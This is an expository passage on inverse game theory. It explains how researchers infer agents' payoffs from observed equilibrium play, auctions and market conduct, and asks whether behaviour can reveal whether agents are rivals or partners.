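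The frequency of the inspector's checks gives us only one equation for the passenger's four unknown payoffs. We could add any amount to both payoffs in a column without affecting the passenger's choice. Payoffs of zero everywhere also satisfy the equation, and so does the original set with every sign reversed. A passenger who enjoyed being caught and regretted every free ride would be just as indifferent at one check in four. We can therefore confuse a goal with its opposite even if we know that both players are perfectly rational, whereas with a single agent we could do so only if we doubted its competence.

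We learn even less about a player who always does the same thing. If the passenger always buys a ticket, we get an inequality rather than an equation, because we know only that buying is at least as good on average as dodging the fare.

### Working backwards from an equilibrium

Researchers call inferring agents' payoffs from their responses to one another inverse game theory. *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) poses it as the problem of explaining and predicting the behaviour of agents who have to anticipate one another. *Inverse Game Theory* (Kuleshov and Schrijvers, 2016) examines how hard it is to compute payoffs that fit the agents' behaviour.

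Kuleshov and Schrijvers consider correlated equilibria, which include Nash equilibria but also allow players to coordinate through a shared signal. Traffic lights are an example. Drivers who obey them are in equilibrium as long as no driver would gain by ignoring the signal. For a player who takes action *x* but could have taken *y*, the condition is

Σ *p*(*x*, *o*) × [*u*(*x*, *o*) − *u*(*y*, *o*)] ≥ 0

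where the sum runs over everything the others might do, *o*. Here *p*(*x*, *o*) is how often that combination occurs, and *u* is the player's payoff. Someone who knows the payoffs and wants to find a Nash equilibrium faces a hard problem even with two players. But once we know the frequencies *p*, each condition is a simple linear inequality in the unknown payoffs, and computers can solve large systems of those quickly. So it can be much easier to explain how people play a game than to predict it.

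The number of payoffs can still be a problem. If twenty people each choose between two actions, there are 1,048,576 combinations, and each person could have a different payoff for each one. Most games that researchers study have more structure. For example, if each person cares only about their own action and those of three neighbours, 16 payoffs per person are enough. Kuleshov and Schrijvers show how to find suitable payoffs efficiently in many games of this kind, provided the observer knows each person's neighbours. If the observer has to work out the neighbours too, the problem is in general NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

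More observations narrow the range of possible payoffs. Kuleshov and Schrijvers give the example of drivers who cross the same city every day, with different roads closed on different days. Each day's traffic adds inequalities, and the drivers' payoffs must satisfy all of them. Payoffs of zero would always satisfy them, so Kuleshov and Schrijvers require the numbers that describe each player's payoffs to add up to 1. Even then, a player who values every outcome equally fits the observations in some games, and the analyst needs another rule to exclude that player, such as a preference for payoffs that are mostly zero.

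The longer version of *Computational Rationalization* (2013) shows how to make predictions without choosing among the payoffs that fit the observed behaviour. Suppose we know which features of a route matter to drivers, such as travel time, distance and the number of junctions, but not how much weight they give each one. A driver's regret is what they could have gained by choosing differently. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell look for predictions that involve no more regret than the observed traffic, whatever the weights are. Usually many predictions qualify, so they choose the most random one, which adds the fewest assumptions.

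So if the real drivers are close to a correlated equilibrium under their true weights, the predicted traffic is about as close to one, even though those weights are still unknown. But the prediction could leave the drivers much better or worse off than they really are, because a game can have infinitely many correlated equilibria with very different total payoffs. Waugh and colleagues can prevent this by also requiring the prediction to match the average features of the observed routes. The method still needs the list of features, though. If drivers avoid a road because it is ugly, and nobody has recorded which roads are ugly, the method can't detect this.

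### How long it takes to learn what fits

An observer can try to describe all the payoffs that would make the observed play an equilibrium, called the feasible set, rather than choose one set of payoffs. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, work out how many rounds of play this takes. In their setting, the observer sees two players repeat the same game with fixed strategies, but knows nothing about their payoffs except that they lie between −1 and 1.

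A tiny difference in behaviour can make an infinite difference to the set of payoffs consistent with it. Suppose Column always plays Left and Row seems always to play Bottom. If Row never plays Top, then Bottom must be at least as good for Row as Top against Left, and it could be much better. But if Row plays Top even once in a million rounds, the two must be equally good, because a perfectly rational player never uses a worse action.

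We need to watch about 3,000 rounds to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an action that Row plays once in a thousand rounds, and about three million if Row plays it once in a million. No fixed number of rounds guarantees a good estimate, because the true frequency could always be lower.

Barbara and colleagues avoid this by assuming that players use each action either never or with at least some minimum probability, π. The number of rounds then grows in proportion to

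log(1/δ) ÷ log(1/(1 − π)) + (*n* + log(1/δ)) ÷ ε²

where *n* is the number of actions each player has, ε is the error we are willing to accept in any payoff, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing that target. The first part is the time it takes to find out which actions the players use at all. The second is the time it takes to measure how often they use them, and it quadruples each time we halve the permitted error. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, no method can do better in the worst case. The method that achieves this rate is very simple: it treats the observed frequencies as if they were exact and lists all the payoffs that fit.

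The other way out is to assume that the players are only approximately rational. If each may fall short of its best response by up to α, a rarely used action no longer has to be exactly as good as the others. The feasible set then changes gradually when the frequencies change, and we don't need a minimum probability. But the number of rounds is now proportional to

(*n* + log(1/δ)) ÷ (ε² × α)

for small errors, so the closer the players are to perfect rationality, the longer we have to watch.

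These figures describe how quickly we can learn the feasible set, but learning it faster doesn't make it smaller. Even with unlimited data on the passenger and the inspector, three of the passenger's four payoffs could take almost any value, and the fourth would follow from them. *Inverse Game Theory* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) selects a single estimate, the incenter, which is a point well inside the set. This makes the estimate less sensitive to small errors, but it isn't evidence that the players' real payoffs are near that point.

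Knowing how the two players' payoffs are related helps much more. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a two-by-two game has only four unknown payoffs instead of eight. If both players randomise between their actions, each player's frequencies give an equation for the same four numbers. The two equations determine the payoffs except for an added constant and a multiplier. The multiplier can be negative, so we can recover the relative sizes of the payoff differences but not which player prefers which outcome.

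### Solving the game again

People often infer payoffs to predict what will happen when circumstances change. They put the inferred payoffs into a new game and look for its equilibrium. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) shows that this method can fail even if the game has not changed.

Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goals of several agents whose actions affect what happens next, but a one-step game is enough to show the difficulty. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag and a hare. They can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose half a stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare is worth 3. If an observer sees both hunt the stag, this shows only that neither would rather switch to hares while the other hunts the stag. Each hunter's payoffs when the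 other hunts hares could be anything. The last two columns below give Freihaut and Ramponi's examples of payoffs that fit this behaviour.

| | True payoffs | First set that fits | Second set that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt the stag | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only the first hunter hunts the stag | 0, 3 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Only the second hunter hunts the stag | 3, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Both hunt hares | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |
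| Equilibria without randomising | Both stag, or both hares | Both stag | Both stag, or exactly one stag |

With the first set of inferred payoffs, hunting the stag is always best, so the game no longer includes the danger of ending up alone with nothing. With the second, one hunter going after the stag while the other catches a hare is an equilibrium. If a computer solved the second game and recommended that outcome, the real hunters would refuse. The one hunting the stag would get nothing and could gain 3 by switching to hares, while the other could gain 1 by joining the stag hunt. Freihaut and Ramponi judge inferred payoffs by the larger of these gains, which is 3 here and would be zero only if the recommended play were an equilibrium of the true game.

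For a single agent in a fixed environment, a reward function may have several optimal policies, but they are all equally good for the agent, so it doesn't matter which one a computer finds. Equilibria of the same game, however, can be worth very different amounts to the players. In the stag hunt, one equilibrium has both hunters hunting the stag, and another has both settling for hares. Even if the inferred payoffs are exactly right, we can't predict from them alone which equilibrium the hunters will play next time.

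Freihaut and Ramponi's remedy is to assume that each player also gets a bonus for varying its choices, which makes its behaviour noisily rational. They say that this makes the equilibrium unique, which is true in zero-sum games, but in the stag hunt it is true only if the hunters make enough mistakes. With a rationality parameter of 1, in the only equilibrium, each hunts the stag about 6 per cent of the time. With a parameter of 5, which means fewer mistakes, there is one equilibrium in which they hunt it 99 per cent of the time and another in which they almost never do.

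### What noisy play adds

In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the quantal response equilibrium, in which every player is noisily rational and correctly anticipates how often the others will make mistakes. In the most common version, the log-odds of choosing one action over another equal the rationality parameter β times the difference in their values, as for an agent acting alone. But in a game, an action's value is its average payoff over what the other players do, so it also depends on their errors.

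Suppose the inspector still checks a quarter of the time, but the passenger is noisily rational with β equal to 1 and buys a ticket 73 per cent of the time. The average payoff from buying must then be about 1 higher than the average payoff from dodging. This rules out zero payoffs, which would make the passenger buy half the time, and the passenger who enjoys being caught, whose reversed payoffs would lead to buying only 27 per cent of the time. The passenger's own behaviour is now informative because noisy players, unlike perfectly rational ones, mix between actions that aren't equally good.

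The payoffs are still far from certain, because we have only one equation for two unknowns, the passenger's gain from having a ticket during a check and the gain from dodging at other times. If checks happen a quarter of the time, gains of 10 and 2 would give having a ticket an average advantage of 1, but so would gains of 4 and 0.

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) works out when such equations fully determine the payoffs in a zero-sum game. If one player has *m* actions and the other has *n*, the frequencies of those actions provide *m* + *n* − 2 equations, so a game with ten actions each has 18 equations for 100 payoffs. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that a known linear formula gives all the payoffs from a smaller set of unknown numbers. The observed play then fits only one set of payoffs if and only if there are as many independent equations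 as unknown numbers.

For example, suppose a thief picks one of ten shops and a guard protects one of them. If the thief picks an unguarded shop, he gains the value of its goods and the guard loses the same amount. Otherwise, neither gains or loses anything. There are now only ten unknown values, so the 18 equations will usually be enough. But if all the shops are equally valuable, the thief and the guard are each equally likely to choose any of them, whether the goods are worth €100 or €1 million. The equations are then not independent enough to determine the value, however many nights we watch. In such cases, Liao and colleagues report a range of possible payoffs.

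These results depend on several assumptions that are hard to confirm by watching the players. The observer has to know β, just as with a single agent. The zero-sum assumption rules out any interests the players have in common. The players must also anticipate one another correctly; otherwise the observer will mistake their false beliefs for payoffs. *What game are we playing?* (2018) also infers payoffs in zero-sum games from noisy play, and it uses this effect in a card game to estimate how likely the players think each card is, which may differ from the true odds. This works because the rules of the game set the remaining payoffs, so the observer doesn't have to infer beliefs and desires together.

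### Choices average over the rival

How often a noisily rational player takes an action depends on the average payoffs of its options, so its behaviour in a single situation doesn't show how much its rival's actions matter to it. Suppose a café can open on Sundays or stay closed, and its rival opens on half of them. One owner earns 10 from opening when the rival is closed and nothing when it is open. Another earns 5 either way. Both expect 5 from opening, so they will open equally often, although the rival's choice affects only the first owner's earnings. If the rival starts opening on four Sundays out of five, the first owner will expect 2 from opening and the second will still expect 5. The first will then open less often, so an observer who has seen both situations can tell the owners apart.

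If today's choices also affect tomorrow's trade, the observer needs more than this. In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) work out how many different situations the observer needs. They assume that the observer knows how much a firm values future profits, and that the firm's payoffs stay the same throughout. They also assume that its choices vary for private reasons, such as an unexpected cost, which follow a known distribution.

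Liu and Lin's smallest case has two states, such as a busy street and a quiet one, and two actions for each firm. The firm being studied therefore has eight payoffs, one for each combination of state, own action and rival's action. Adding the same constant to all eight would not change its choices, so seven numbers remain to be found. Liu and Lin prove that finding them requires observations under at least two transition laws and three rival policies. A transition law gives the probability of each next state, given the firms' actions.

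The second transition law is necessary because the firm's payoffs, like the rewards of an agent acting alone, can contain potential shaping that behaviour doesn't reveal. As long as the same actions lead to the same states, shaping changes today's profit and the value of the future in ways that cancel out, however often the rival changes its behaviour.

It is less obvious why two rival policies aren't enough, since the rival has only two actions. Suppose we add the amounts in the middle columns of this table to the café's payoffs, whether or not the café itself opens:

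| Street | Added if the rival is closed | Added if the rival is open | Average if the rival follows policy 1 | Average under policy 2 | Average under policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | −1 | 3 | 0 (open 25% of the time) | 2 (open 75%) | 1 (open 50%) |
| Quiet | −4 | 4 | 0 (open 50% of the time) | 2 (open 75%) | 0 (open 50%) |

The café gets the amounts whether or not it opens today, so they can't affect whether it prefers to open. They could matter only by making one kind of street more attractive in the long run. Under the first policy, they average 0 on both streets, and under the second they average 2 on both, so the café has no reason to change its behaviour. Under the third policy, the busy street is worth 1 more than the quiet one, so a café that can influence which street comes next will respond. For any two rival policies, we can find amounts that don't change the café's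 behaviour under either one, whatever the transition law.

With more rivals, the number of policies the observer needs depends on how the rivals' effects on profit combine. Suppose a firm has five rivals, each either in the market or out of it. If their effects add up, the observer needs seven policies, provided there are enough states. If every combination of rivals can have its own effect, the observer needs 33.

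The number of policies a rival follows doesn't show how precisely an observer can measure its effect. A rival that opens 50.0, 50.1 and 50.2 per cent of the time in three periods is following three different policies, but random variation in the data will hide such small differences. Liu and Lin prove that if the differences become ten times smaller, an observer needs roughly a hundred times as much data to measure the effect of a single rival, and roughly ten thousand times as much to measure an effect that depends on two rivals being present together. Changing the transition law as well doesn't avoid this need for more data, so an observer who can't influence the rivals has to hope that their behaviour varies enough.

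### American and Southwest

Liu and Lin looked at how much variation of this kind exists in a real market. They used records of American Airlines and Southwest Airlines on routes between large US cities from 2016 to 2019 to see what they could learn about how Southwest's presence affected American's payoffs. Keeping only the routes where both airlines appeared left 2,204 observations on 241 routes, with each observation covering one route for three months. They counted an airline as present if it made at least twelve flights in those three months.

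Southwest was present in 95.4 per cent of the observations, so there were few chances to see how American behaved without it. To find variation in Southwest's policy, Liu and Lin divided the data into six groups by period and distance and compared Southwest's behaviour across them. They also tried four other divisions. In three of the five, the differences between groups were no larger than chance alone could produce.

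Liu and Lin measured payoffs in the same units as the log-odds of American's choices, which covered a range of 8.9 units. In the main version, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the best-measured payoff difference that depended on Southwest was 52.7 units wide. They roughly calculated that narrowing it to 8.9 units would take about 35 times as much information. A model in which American ignored Southwest completely also fitted the data acceptably.

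The data could hardly have shown whether American cared about Southwest, so they don't support the conclusion that it didn't. Liu and Lin present the result as a test of what such data can measure, not as an estimate of anyone's payoffs. The data may be even less informative than the figures suggest, because the groups also differed in fuel prices and kinds of routes, so American's payoffs may not have been the same in all of them. The interval of 52.7 was also for the best case. Some payoff differences that depended on Southwest would have remained unknown with any amount of data from the same situations.

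### What a bid reveals

Payoffs are much easier to recover in auctions, because the rules determine most of a bidder's payoff. In a first-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder gets the item and pays what they bid. If a bidder cares only about the item and money, the only unknown in their payoff is how much the item is worth to them. In 2000, Emmanuel Guerre, Isabelle Perrigne and Quang Vuong showed how to work out that value from the bids.

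Suppose there are two bidders, and we have seen enough auctions to know that each one's bids are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. A bidder who values the item at *v* and bids *b* gains *v* − *b* by winning. The other bidder bids less than *b* with probability 2*b*, as long as *b* is no more than 0.5. The average gain is therefore

(*v* − *b*) × 2*b*

A higher bid wins more often but leaves less profit. Average profit is highest when the bid *b* is half the value *v*, so a bid of 0.3 implies a value of 0.6. At that value, bidding 0.3 gives a 0.6 chance of a 0.3 profit, or 0.18 on average, while bidding either 0.25 or 0.35 gives only 0.175.

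The general formula is

*v* = *b* + *G*(*b*) ÷ *g*(*b*)

where *G*(*b*) is the probability that the highest competing bid is below *b*, and *g*(*b*) is how quickly that probability rises as *b* increases. In the example, *G* is 0.6 and *g* is 2, so the bidder has shaded their bid by 0.3. As with the passenger and the inspector, we learn what one player wants by looking at what the other does. But the passenger had only two options, while a bidder can raise or lower a bid by any small amount. The fact that no small change would help gives us a separate equation for every bid, and each equation has only one unknown.

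Averaging over the rival's behaviour hid a lot in the airline data but does no harm here, because a bidder's payoff depends on the rival only through who wins, and the rules specify exactly how. We can also partly check the formula's assumptions. People who value an item more should bid more, so if the inferred values sometimes fall as the bids rise, at least some bidders aren't behaving as we assumed.

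Passing this check doesn't guarantee that the values are right. Suppose the bidders dislike risk, and each cares about the square root of their profit instead of the profit itself. They would then bid higher to reduce the chance of losing, and a bid of 0.3 would imply a value of only 0.45. The inferred values rise with the bids under either assumption, so these auctions alone can't tell us which value is correct. The formula also assumes that each bidder's value is independent of the others' and that every bidder knows how the others tend to bid. It would mislead us about companies bidding for an oil field, where one company's high bid may reflect information that would have changed what the others thought the field was worth.

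### Bidders who are still learning

Bidders need experience to know how others bid, and in some auctions conditions change too quickly for them to settle into an equilibrium. Search engines, for example, auction advertising space each time someone types in a query. Denis Nekipelov, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos (2015) studied how to infer what a click is worth to the advertisers in such auctions. They assumed only that the advertisers learned well enough to have little regret, not that they were in equilibrium. An advertiser has little regret if it could not have done much better over the whole period by making the same bid every time.

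Suppose an advertiser changes its bids from hour to hour, and on an average day gets 100 clicks for €40. The search engine can use the other advertisers' bids to work out what a fixed bid would have brought instead. A high fixed bid would have brought 120 clicks for €60, and a low one 70 clicks for €25. If the advertiser doesn't regret passing up the high bid, the extra 20 clicks can't have been worth more than the extra €20, so a click is worth at most €1. If it doesn't regret passing up the low bid either, the 30 clicks it would have lost must be worth at least the €15 it would have saved, so a click is worth at least €0.50.

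The range of possible values depends on how much regret we allow. If the advertiser may have missed out on up to €5 a day, a click could be worth anything from about 33 cents to €1.25. Sometimes no value fits without regret. If the high fixed bid would have cost only €45, the advertiser would have no regret about it only if a click were worth at most 25 cents, which contradicts the minimum of 50 cents. We then have to allow at least €3 of regret a day, and at exactly €3 the only value that fits is 40 cents. Because the record alone doesn't show how well the advertiser has learned, an observer has to estimate the value and the regret together.

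This is connected to the games that Kuleshov and Schrijvers study, because players who learn without regret can reach a correlated equilibrium. But they point out that their method is for games in which the players know one another's payoffs, whereas advertisers keep the value of a click private.

Having no regret about fixed bids is a modest standard. An advertiser could meet it and still lose money by not bidding more at weekends, when people are more likely to buy. Because the standard is modest, it is easier to believe than equilibrium, but it gives a range of values instead of a single number. It is still an assumption about what the advertiser wants. If a company bids high to use up a competitor's advertising budget, the search engine's record of clicks and costs may look ordinary, and the method will still return a value per click.

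## Can behaviour show whether two agents are rivals or partners?

To call two agents rivals or partners, we need to know how each one's payoff depends on what the other does or gets. Their choices often give us no information about this. For example, an advertiser that wants a competitor to do badly may bid high to use up the competitor's budget, but an advertiser that doesn't care about the competitor may also bid high because its clicks are valuable.

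### Degrees of rivalry

Game theorists define rivalry by comparing the players' payoffs across all possible outcomes. The players' preferences are exactly opposed in a zero-sum game and rank the outcomes the same way in a common-interest game, but most games are mixed. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives the example of two self-driving cars, each choosing between a motorway and a seafront road. A car gets 6 for the motorway and 2 for the seafront, minus a penalty if both take the same road. Each would like to have the motorway to itself, but neither wants a traffic jam. The best average payoff they can reach is 4, although it would be 6 if both could have their favourite outcome at once.

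Sourbut and colleagues also measure how similar two players' preferences are. Much as Skalse and Abate do for reward functions, they put each player's payoffs into a standard form and then measure the distance between the two sets of numbers. In the version they use for their experiments, the formula comes to

alignment = 1 − √((1 − *r*) ÷ 2)

where *r* is the correlation between the two players' payoffs across all outcomes. Identical preferences score 1, opposite preferences score 0, and uncorrelated payoffs score about 0.29. Sourbut and colleagues designed this score to compare a person's preferences with those of a machine acting for them, but it works for any two players. For a group, they compare each member with an imaginary player who wants the highest total payoff, and they give more weight to members with stronger preferences.

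Two agents with a low score may still cooperate. The stag hunters, who get 4 each for a shared stag and 3 for a hare, score only 0.29, although they agree that catching the stag together is best. The score counts every outcome equally, including those in which one hunter gets a hare and the other gets nothing. Sourbut and colleagues include unlikely outcomes to separate what agents prefer from how well they play.

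Sourbut and colleagues show that alignment is fairly easy to estimate from a sample of outcomes, but their samples include the payoffs that everyone received. The agents' capability is harder to estimate. Two cars that keep getting stuck in the same jam may want the same road, or they may just be bad at coordinating. To separate these explanations, the researchers need to see the agents act both alone and together, again with their payoffs. An observer who sees only behaviour has to work out the payoffs first.

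### Payoffs that never affect choice

Suppose a bakery shares a courtyard with a bar. Every Saturday the bakery opens either early or late, and the bar either holds a concert or doesn't. The bakery earns 1 more by opening early, whatever the bar does. These are the bakery's payoffs:

| | The bar holds a concert | No concert |
|---|---|---|
| The bakery opens early | 1 + *k* | 1 |
| The bakery opens late | *k* | 0 |

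The number *k* is the concert's effect on the bakery. If the audience buys a lot of bread, *k* might be 5, and if the noise drives customers away, it might be −5. The bakery opens early in both cases. Its mistakes don't reveal *k* either, because a noisily rational bakery responds only to the difference between its two options, which is 1 whatever *k* is.

Suppose the bar earns 1 more by holding a concert, whatever the bakery does. The alignment between the two businesses is then about 0.90 if *k* is 5 and almost 0 if *k* is −5. An observer who has watched them for years, and knows exactly how much each gains from its own choices, still can't tell whether they are nearly perfect partners or nearly perfect rivals.

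The same is true in any game. Let *u*(*x*, *o*) be a player's payoff from action *x* when the others do *o*, and add any amount *f*(*o*) that depends only on the others. The comparison between actions *x* and *y* stays the same:

[*u*(*x*, *o*) + *f*(*o*)] − [*u*(*y*, *o*) + *f*(*o*)] = *u*(*x*, *o*) − *u*(*y*, *o*)

Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, call such an addition nonstrategic. In a purely nonstrategic game, as *Decomposition of games* (2019) defines it, each player's payoff depends only on the other players' choices. Candogan and colleagues give the example of the "battle of the sexes", in which two people want to go out together but prefer different events. Adding 1 to the first person's payoff whenever the second chooses event O leaves the equilibria unchanged but makes the first person better off in one of them. When every player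 has two actions, such additions account for half of the numbers needed to describe the payoffs, which is one reason the feasible set of payoffs is so large.

Nonstrategic amounts can make an equilibrium good or bad for the players. Suppose opening early changes the bar's payoff by *k*, and a concert changes the bakery's payoff by the same *k*. Whatever *k* is, the bakery opens early and the bar holds concerts. If *k* is 5, each gets 6, the most that either could get. If *k* is −5, each gets −4, and both would be better off if the bakery opened late and the bar stayed quiet. The second case is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

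Choices do reveal some information about rivalry. Candogan and colleagues remove the nonstrategic part of a game, then divide the rest into a potential part, which reflects common interests, and a harmonic part, which reflects conflict. In a two-player game, the harmonic part is zero-sum. Matching pennies is a purely harmonic game. Each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ, so adding nonstrategic amounts to their payoffs couldn't give them identical preferences. In the stag hunt, each hunter has more reason to hunt the stag if the other does too, so adding nonstrategic amounts couldn't make the game zero-sum. The bakery's best choice doesn't depend on the bar's, so we can't rule out either identical preferences or a zero-sum game.

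Even in the stag hunt, we can't tell from best responses what the hunters want from each other. Suppose each hunter loses 3 whenever the other hunts the stag, perhaps because the chase frightens other game. Their best responses don't change, but a shared stag is now worth 1 to each and a hare is worth 3 if both hunt hares, so each would prefer that they both hunt hares. Their alignment rises from 0.29 to 1 because their payoffs are now equal in every outcome.

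### Chances to influence the other

We can learn about the missing amount when one agent can affect what the other does, because the amount then becomes a difference between the first agent's own options. Suppose the bar waits to see when the bakery opens, and holds a concert only if the bakery opens early. The bakery gets 1 + *k* for opening early and nothing for opening late. If *k* is 5 it will open early, and if *k* is −5 it will open late. The bakery's payoffs are the same as before, but its choice now shows whether concerts harm it by more than it gains from opening early.

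Payments can show how much the concerts matter to the bakery. If it would pay the bar 3 to cancel a concert but not 6, the concert costs it between 3 and 6. A refusal to pay anything is weaker evidence, because the bakery may expect the bar to cancel anyway, hope another neighbour will pay, or be holding out for a lower price.

The bakery could also help the bar by lending it chairs, or try to block the concert by complaining to the council. Suppose complaining costs 1 and reduces the chance of a concert from 70 to 50 per cent. A rational bakery will complain only if a concert costs it at least 5. To work this out, we need to know both what the bakery does and what it thinks a complaint will achieve.

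Threats are harder to interpret. A bakery that threatens to complain clearly wants to influence the bar, but it may not mind the concerts and may only want to be paid to keep quiet. A complaint made at the bakery's own expense, after it had given up hope of being paid, would be better evidence that the concerts harm it.

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can influence each other without payments or complaints. In the prisoner's dilemma between the bakery and the bar, the two could settle into a pattern where the bakery opens late as long as the bar stays quiet. A business that breaks the pattern gains 1 that week, but gets −4 every week afterwards if the other then stops cooperating for good. Restraint is worthwhile if each business values next week's payoff at least a fifth as much as this week's. If *k* were 5, neither would have a reason to hold back. So when two agents regularly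 give up a gain for each other's sake, that is good evidence that each would otherwise be harmed.

If the bakery always opens early and the bar holds a concert every week, they may be helping each other, or harming each other and unable to stop. Their behaviour doesn't show which, because carrying on despite the harm is also an equilibrium of the repeated game.

### Helping and hindering

An agent may also want another to succeed or fail for its own sake. The bakery might complain because it loses customers, or because its owner can't stand the owner of the bar. Ullman and colleagues studied how people recognise motives of the second kind. In their model, a social agent's reward is

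ρ × (the other agent's expected reward) − the cost of its own action

where ρ is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer. Suppose a helper can spend 2 units of effort to move a boulder, which would raise the other agent's expected reward by 0.5. It will do so only if ρ is at least 4. The observer doesn't need to know either agent's goal beforehand, because the model infers both together by Bayesian inverse planning.

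To test the model, Ullman and colleagues showed 20 adults animations of a small and a large agent in a maze that contained a flower and a tree. The large agent could push the small one, and in half of the 24 scenarios it could also push a boulder. The small agent's moves failed about 40 per cent of the time, so it could often benefit from help. Each scenario appeared in four versions of different lengths, which made 96 videos. After each video, participants chose whether the large agent wanted the flower, wanted the tree, was helping the small agent or was hindering it, and they rated their confidence.

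Ullman and colleagues compared their model with one that ignored goals and plans. The second model used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents and how far the small agent was from each object. They fitted the weights of these cues to the participants' answers.

| Judgement about the large agent | Correlation with inverse planning | Correlation with visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| All four goals together | 0.83 | 0.77 |
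| It wants the flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| It wants the tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| It is helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| It is hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Helping as opposed to hindering | 0.73 | 0.44 |

The cues worked slightly better when the large agent wanted an object, since an agent that wants the flower usually moves towards it. Helping has no typical movement. The large agent could help by pushing the small one along, moving a boulder or stepping out of the way, and it could also hinder by pushing. When Ullman and colleagues fitted the cues to the scenarios without boulders and then tested them on the others, the correlation fell to 0.42. The planning model could infer the same goal from these different movements. After people had seen a whole video, the goal they thought most likely matched the model's in 23 of the 24 scenarios.

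In one of the shorter videos, the small agent was almost at the flower when the large one pushed it a step closer and then went off to the tree. People took the push as help, but the model didn't, because the small agent would soon have got there anyway and a real helper could have saved its energy. Ullman and colleagues also point out that people often help others pursue goals they are unlikely to reach, which their model doesn't allow for.

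The participants could choose among only four goals, and none of these was to help the small agent in order to gain something from it. Outside the maze, help often has such a motive. If the bakery lends the bar chairs, it may like the bar's owner, or it may just want to sell bread to the audience. We could check whether it still lends the chairs when it is closed for the day. Until then, its help shows only that the bakery wants the concert to go ahead.

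### Competition or cartel

Economists have a similar problem with firms that sell the same product. If the price is high, the firms may be colluding or their costs may be high. An outsider can often see prices and quantities but not costs. *The Oligopoly Solution Concept Is Identified* (Bresnahan, 1982) showed that the right kind of change in demand can distinguish between these explanations.

Suppose buyers will take a total quantity Q at a price of P = 10 − Q. The price is 6, so the firms sell 4 units. Three explanations fit:

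- Under perfect competition, each firm takes the price as given and keeps producing until the next unit costs as much as it sells for. The cost per unit must be 6.
- In a Cournot duopoly, two firms choose their quantities at the same time, and each quantity is a best response to the other. The cost per unit must be 4.
- In a cartel, the firms choose the total quantity that maximises their joint profit. The cost per unit must be 2.

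All three are cases of one equation,

P − θ × Q × (fall in price per extra unit sold) = cost of the next unit

Economists call θ the conduct parameter. It is 0 for perfect competition, 1 for a cartel and 1/*n* for a Cournot market with *n* identical firms. In the example, the equation becomes 6 − 4θ = cost, which is one equation with two unknowns.

A rise in demand still doesn't show whether the firms are a cartel or competitors. If demand becomes P = 12 − Q, a cartel with a unit cost of 2 will sell 5 units at a price of 7. A competitive industry with a constant unit cost of 6 would have kept the price at 6, but one whose costs rise with output can behave exactly as the cartel does. If its next unit costs 2 + Q, it would also have sold 4 units at 6 before the change and 5 units at 7 after it. This industry would match the cartel however far demand moved up or down.

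Bresnahan's solution is to look for a change that tilts the demand curve. Suppose the price of a substitute changes and demand becomes P = 14 − 2Q. Buyers will still take 4 units at a price of 6, but they are now less sensitive to price.

| Explanation | Cost per unit | Price before | Price after | Units sold after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect competition | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Cournot duopoly | 4 | 6 | 7.33 | 3.33 |
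| Cartel | 2 | 6 | 8 | 3 |

Competitive firms, including those in the industry with rising costs, have no reason to change anything, because the price and the cost of the next unit are both still 6. The cartel cuts its output because each unit it holds back now raises the price by 2 instead of 1.

Some changes in the slope of demand don't help the observer choose between the three explanations. If the number of buyers doubles and their tastes stay the same, demand becomes P = 10 − Q/2, and all three explanations predict that the firms will sell 8 units at a price of 6. Matsumura and Otani (2024), in *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets*, prove more generally that if the observer knows the demand curve, and whatever moves demand doesn't affect costs, the observer can work out θ unless demand changes only in its slope or only in its intercept.

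Economists had long relied on a different condition, which Lawrence Lau published alongside Bresnahan's paper in 1982. Matsumura and Otani found a gap in Lau's proof. Explaining the same prices with a different θ requires a different cost curve, and Lau overlooked that this curve might have to change whenever demand did. Such a curve would contradict the assumption that costs don't depend on demand.

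### Why the test can mislead

Bresnahan's test needs good data as well as the right change in demand. In 2012 Jeffrey Perloff and Edward Shen argued that his linear model can't determine θ when there are no random disturbances, because the variables then move too closely together. *Resolving the Conflict on Conduct Parameter Estimation in Homogeneous Goods Markets* (2023), by Matsumura and Otani, defends Bresnahan. In its simulations, the estimates became accurate with larger samples, provided the analyst properly included the causes of changes in demand.

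It is also unclear which feature of the firms θ measures. In the original theory, θ reflects each firm's beliefs about how its competitors will react to it. Matsumura and Otani explain that these beliefs needn't match how the competitors really react. They credit Marc Escrihuela-Villar with another interpretation, in which each firm gives some weight to its competitors' profits. For two identical firms that choose quantities, θ is then (1 + *w*) ÷ 2, where *w* is the weight. We get a Cournot duopoly if each firm cares only about its own profit (*w* = 0) and a cartel if it cares equally about both firms' profits (*w* = 1).

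On this interpretation, a firm resembles the helpers and hinderers in Ullman and colleagues' maze, and perfect competition corresponds to a weight of −1. Two firms that each wanted to hurt the other as much as to enrich themselves would charge the same price as firms that took the price as given, so a low θ doesn't prove hostility. Cartel members may restrain themselves only to keep the others from cutting prices, so a high θ doesn't prove goodwill either.

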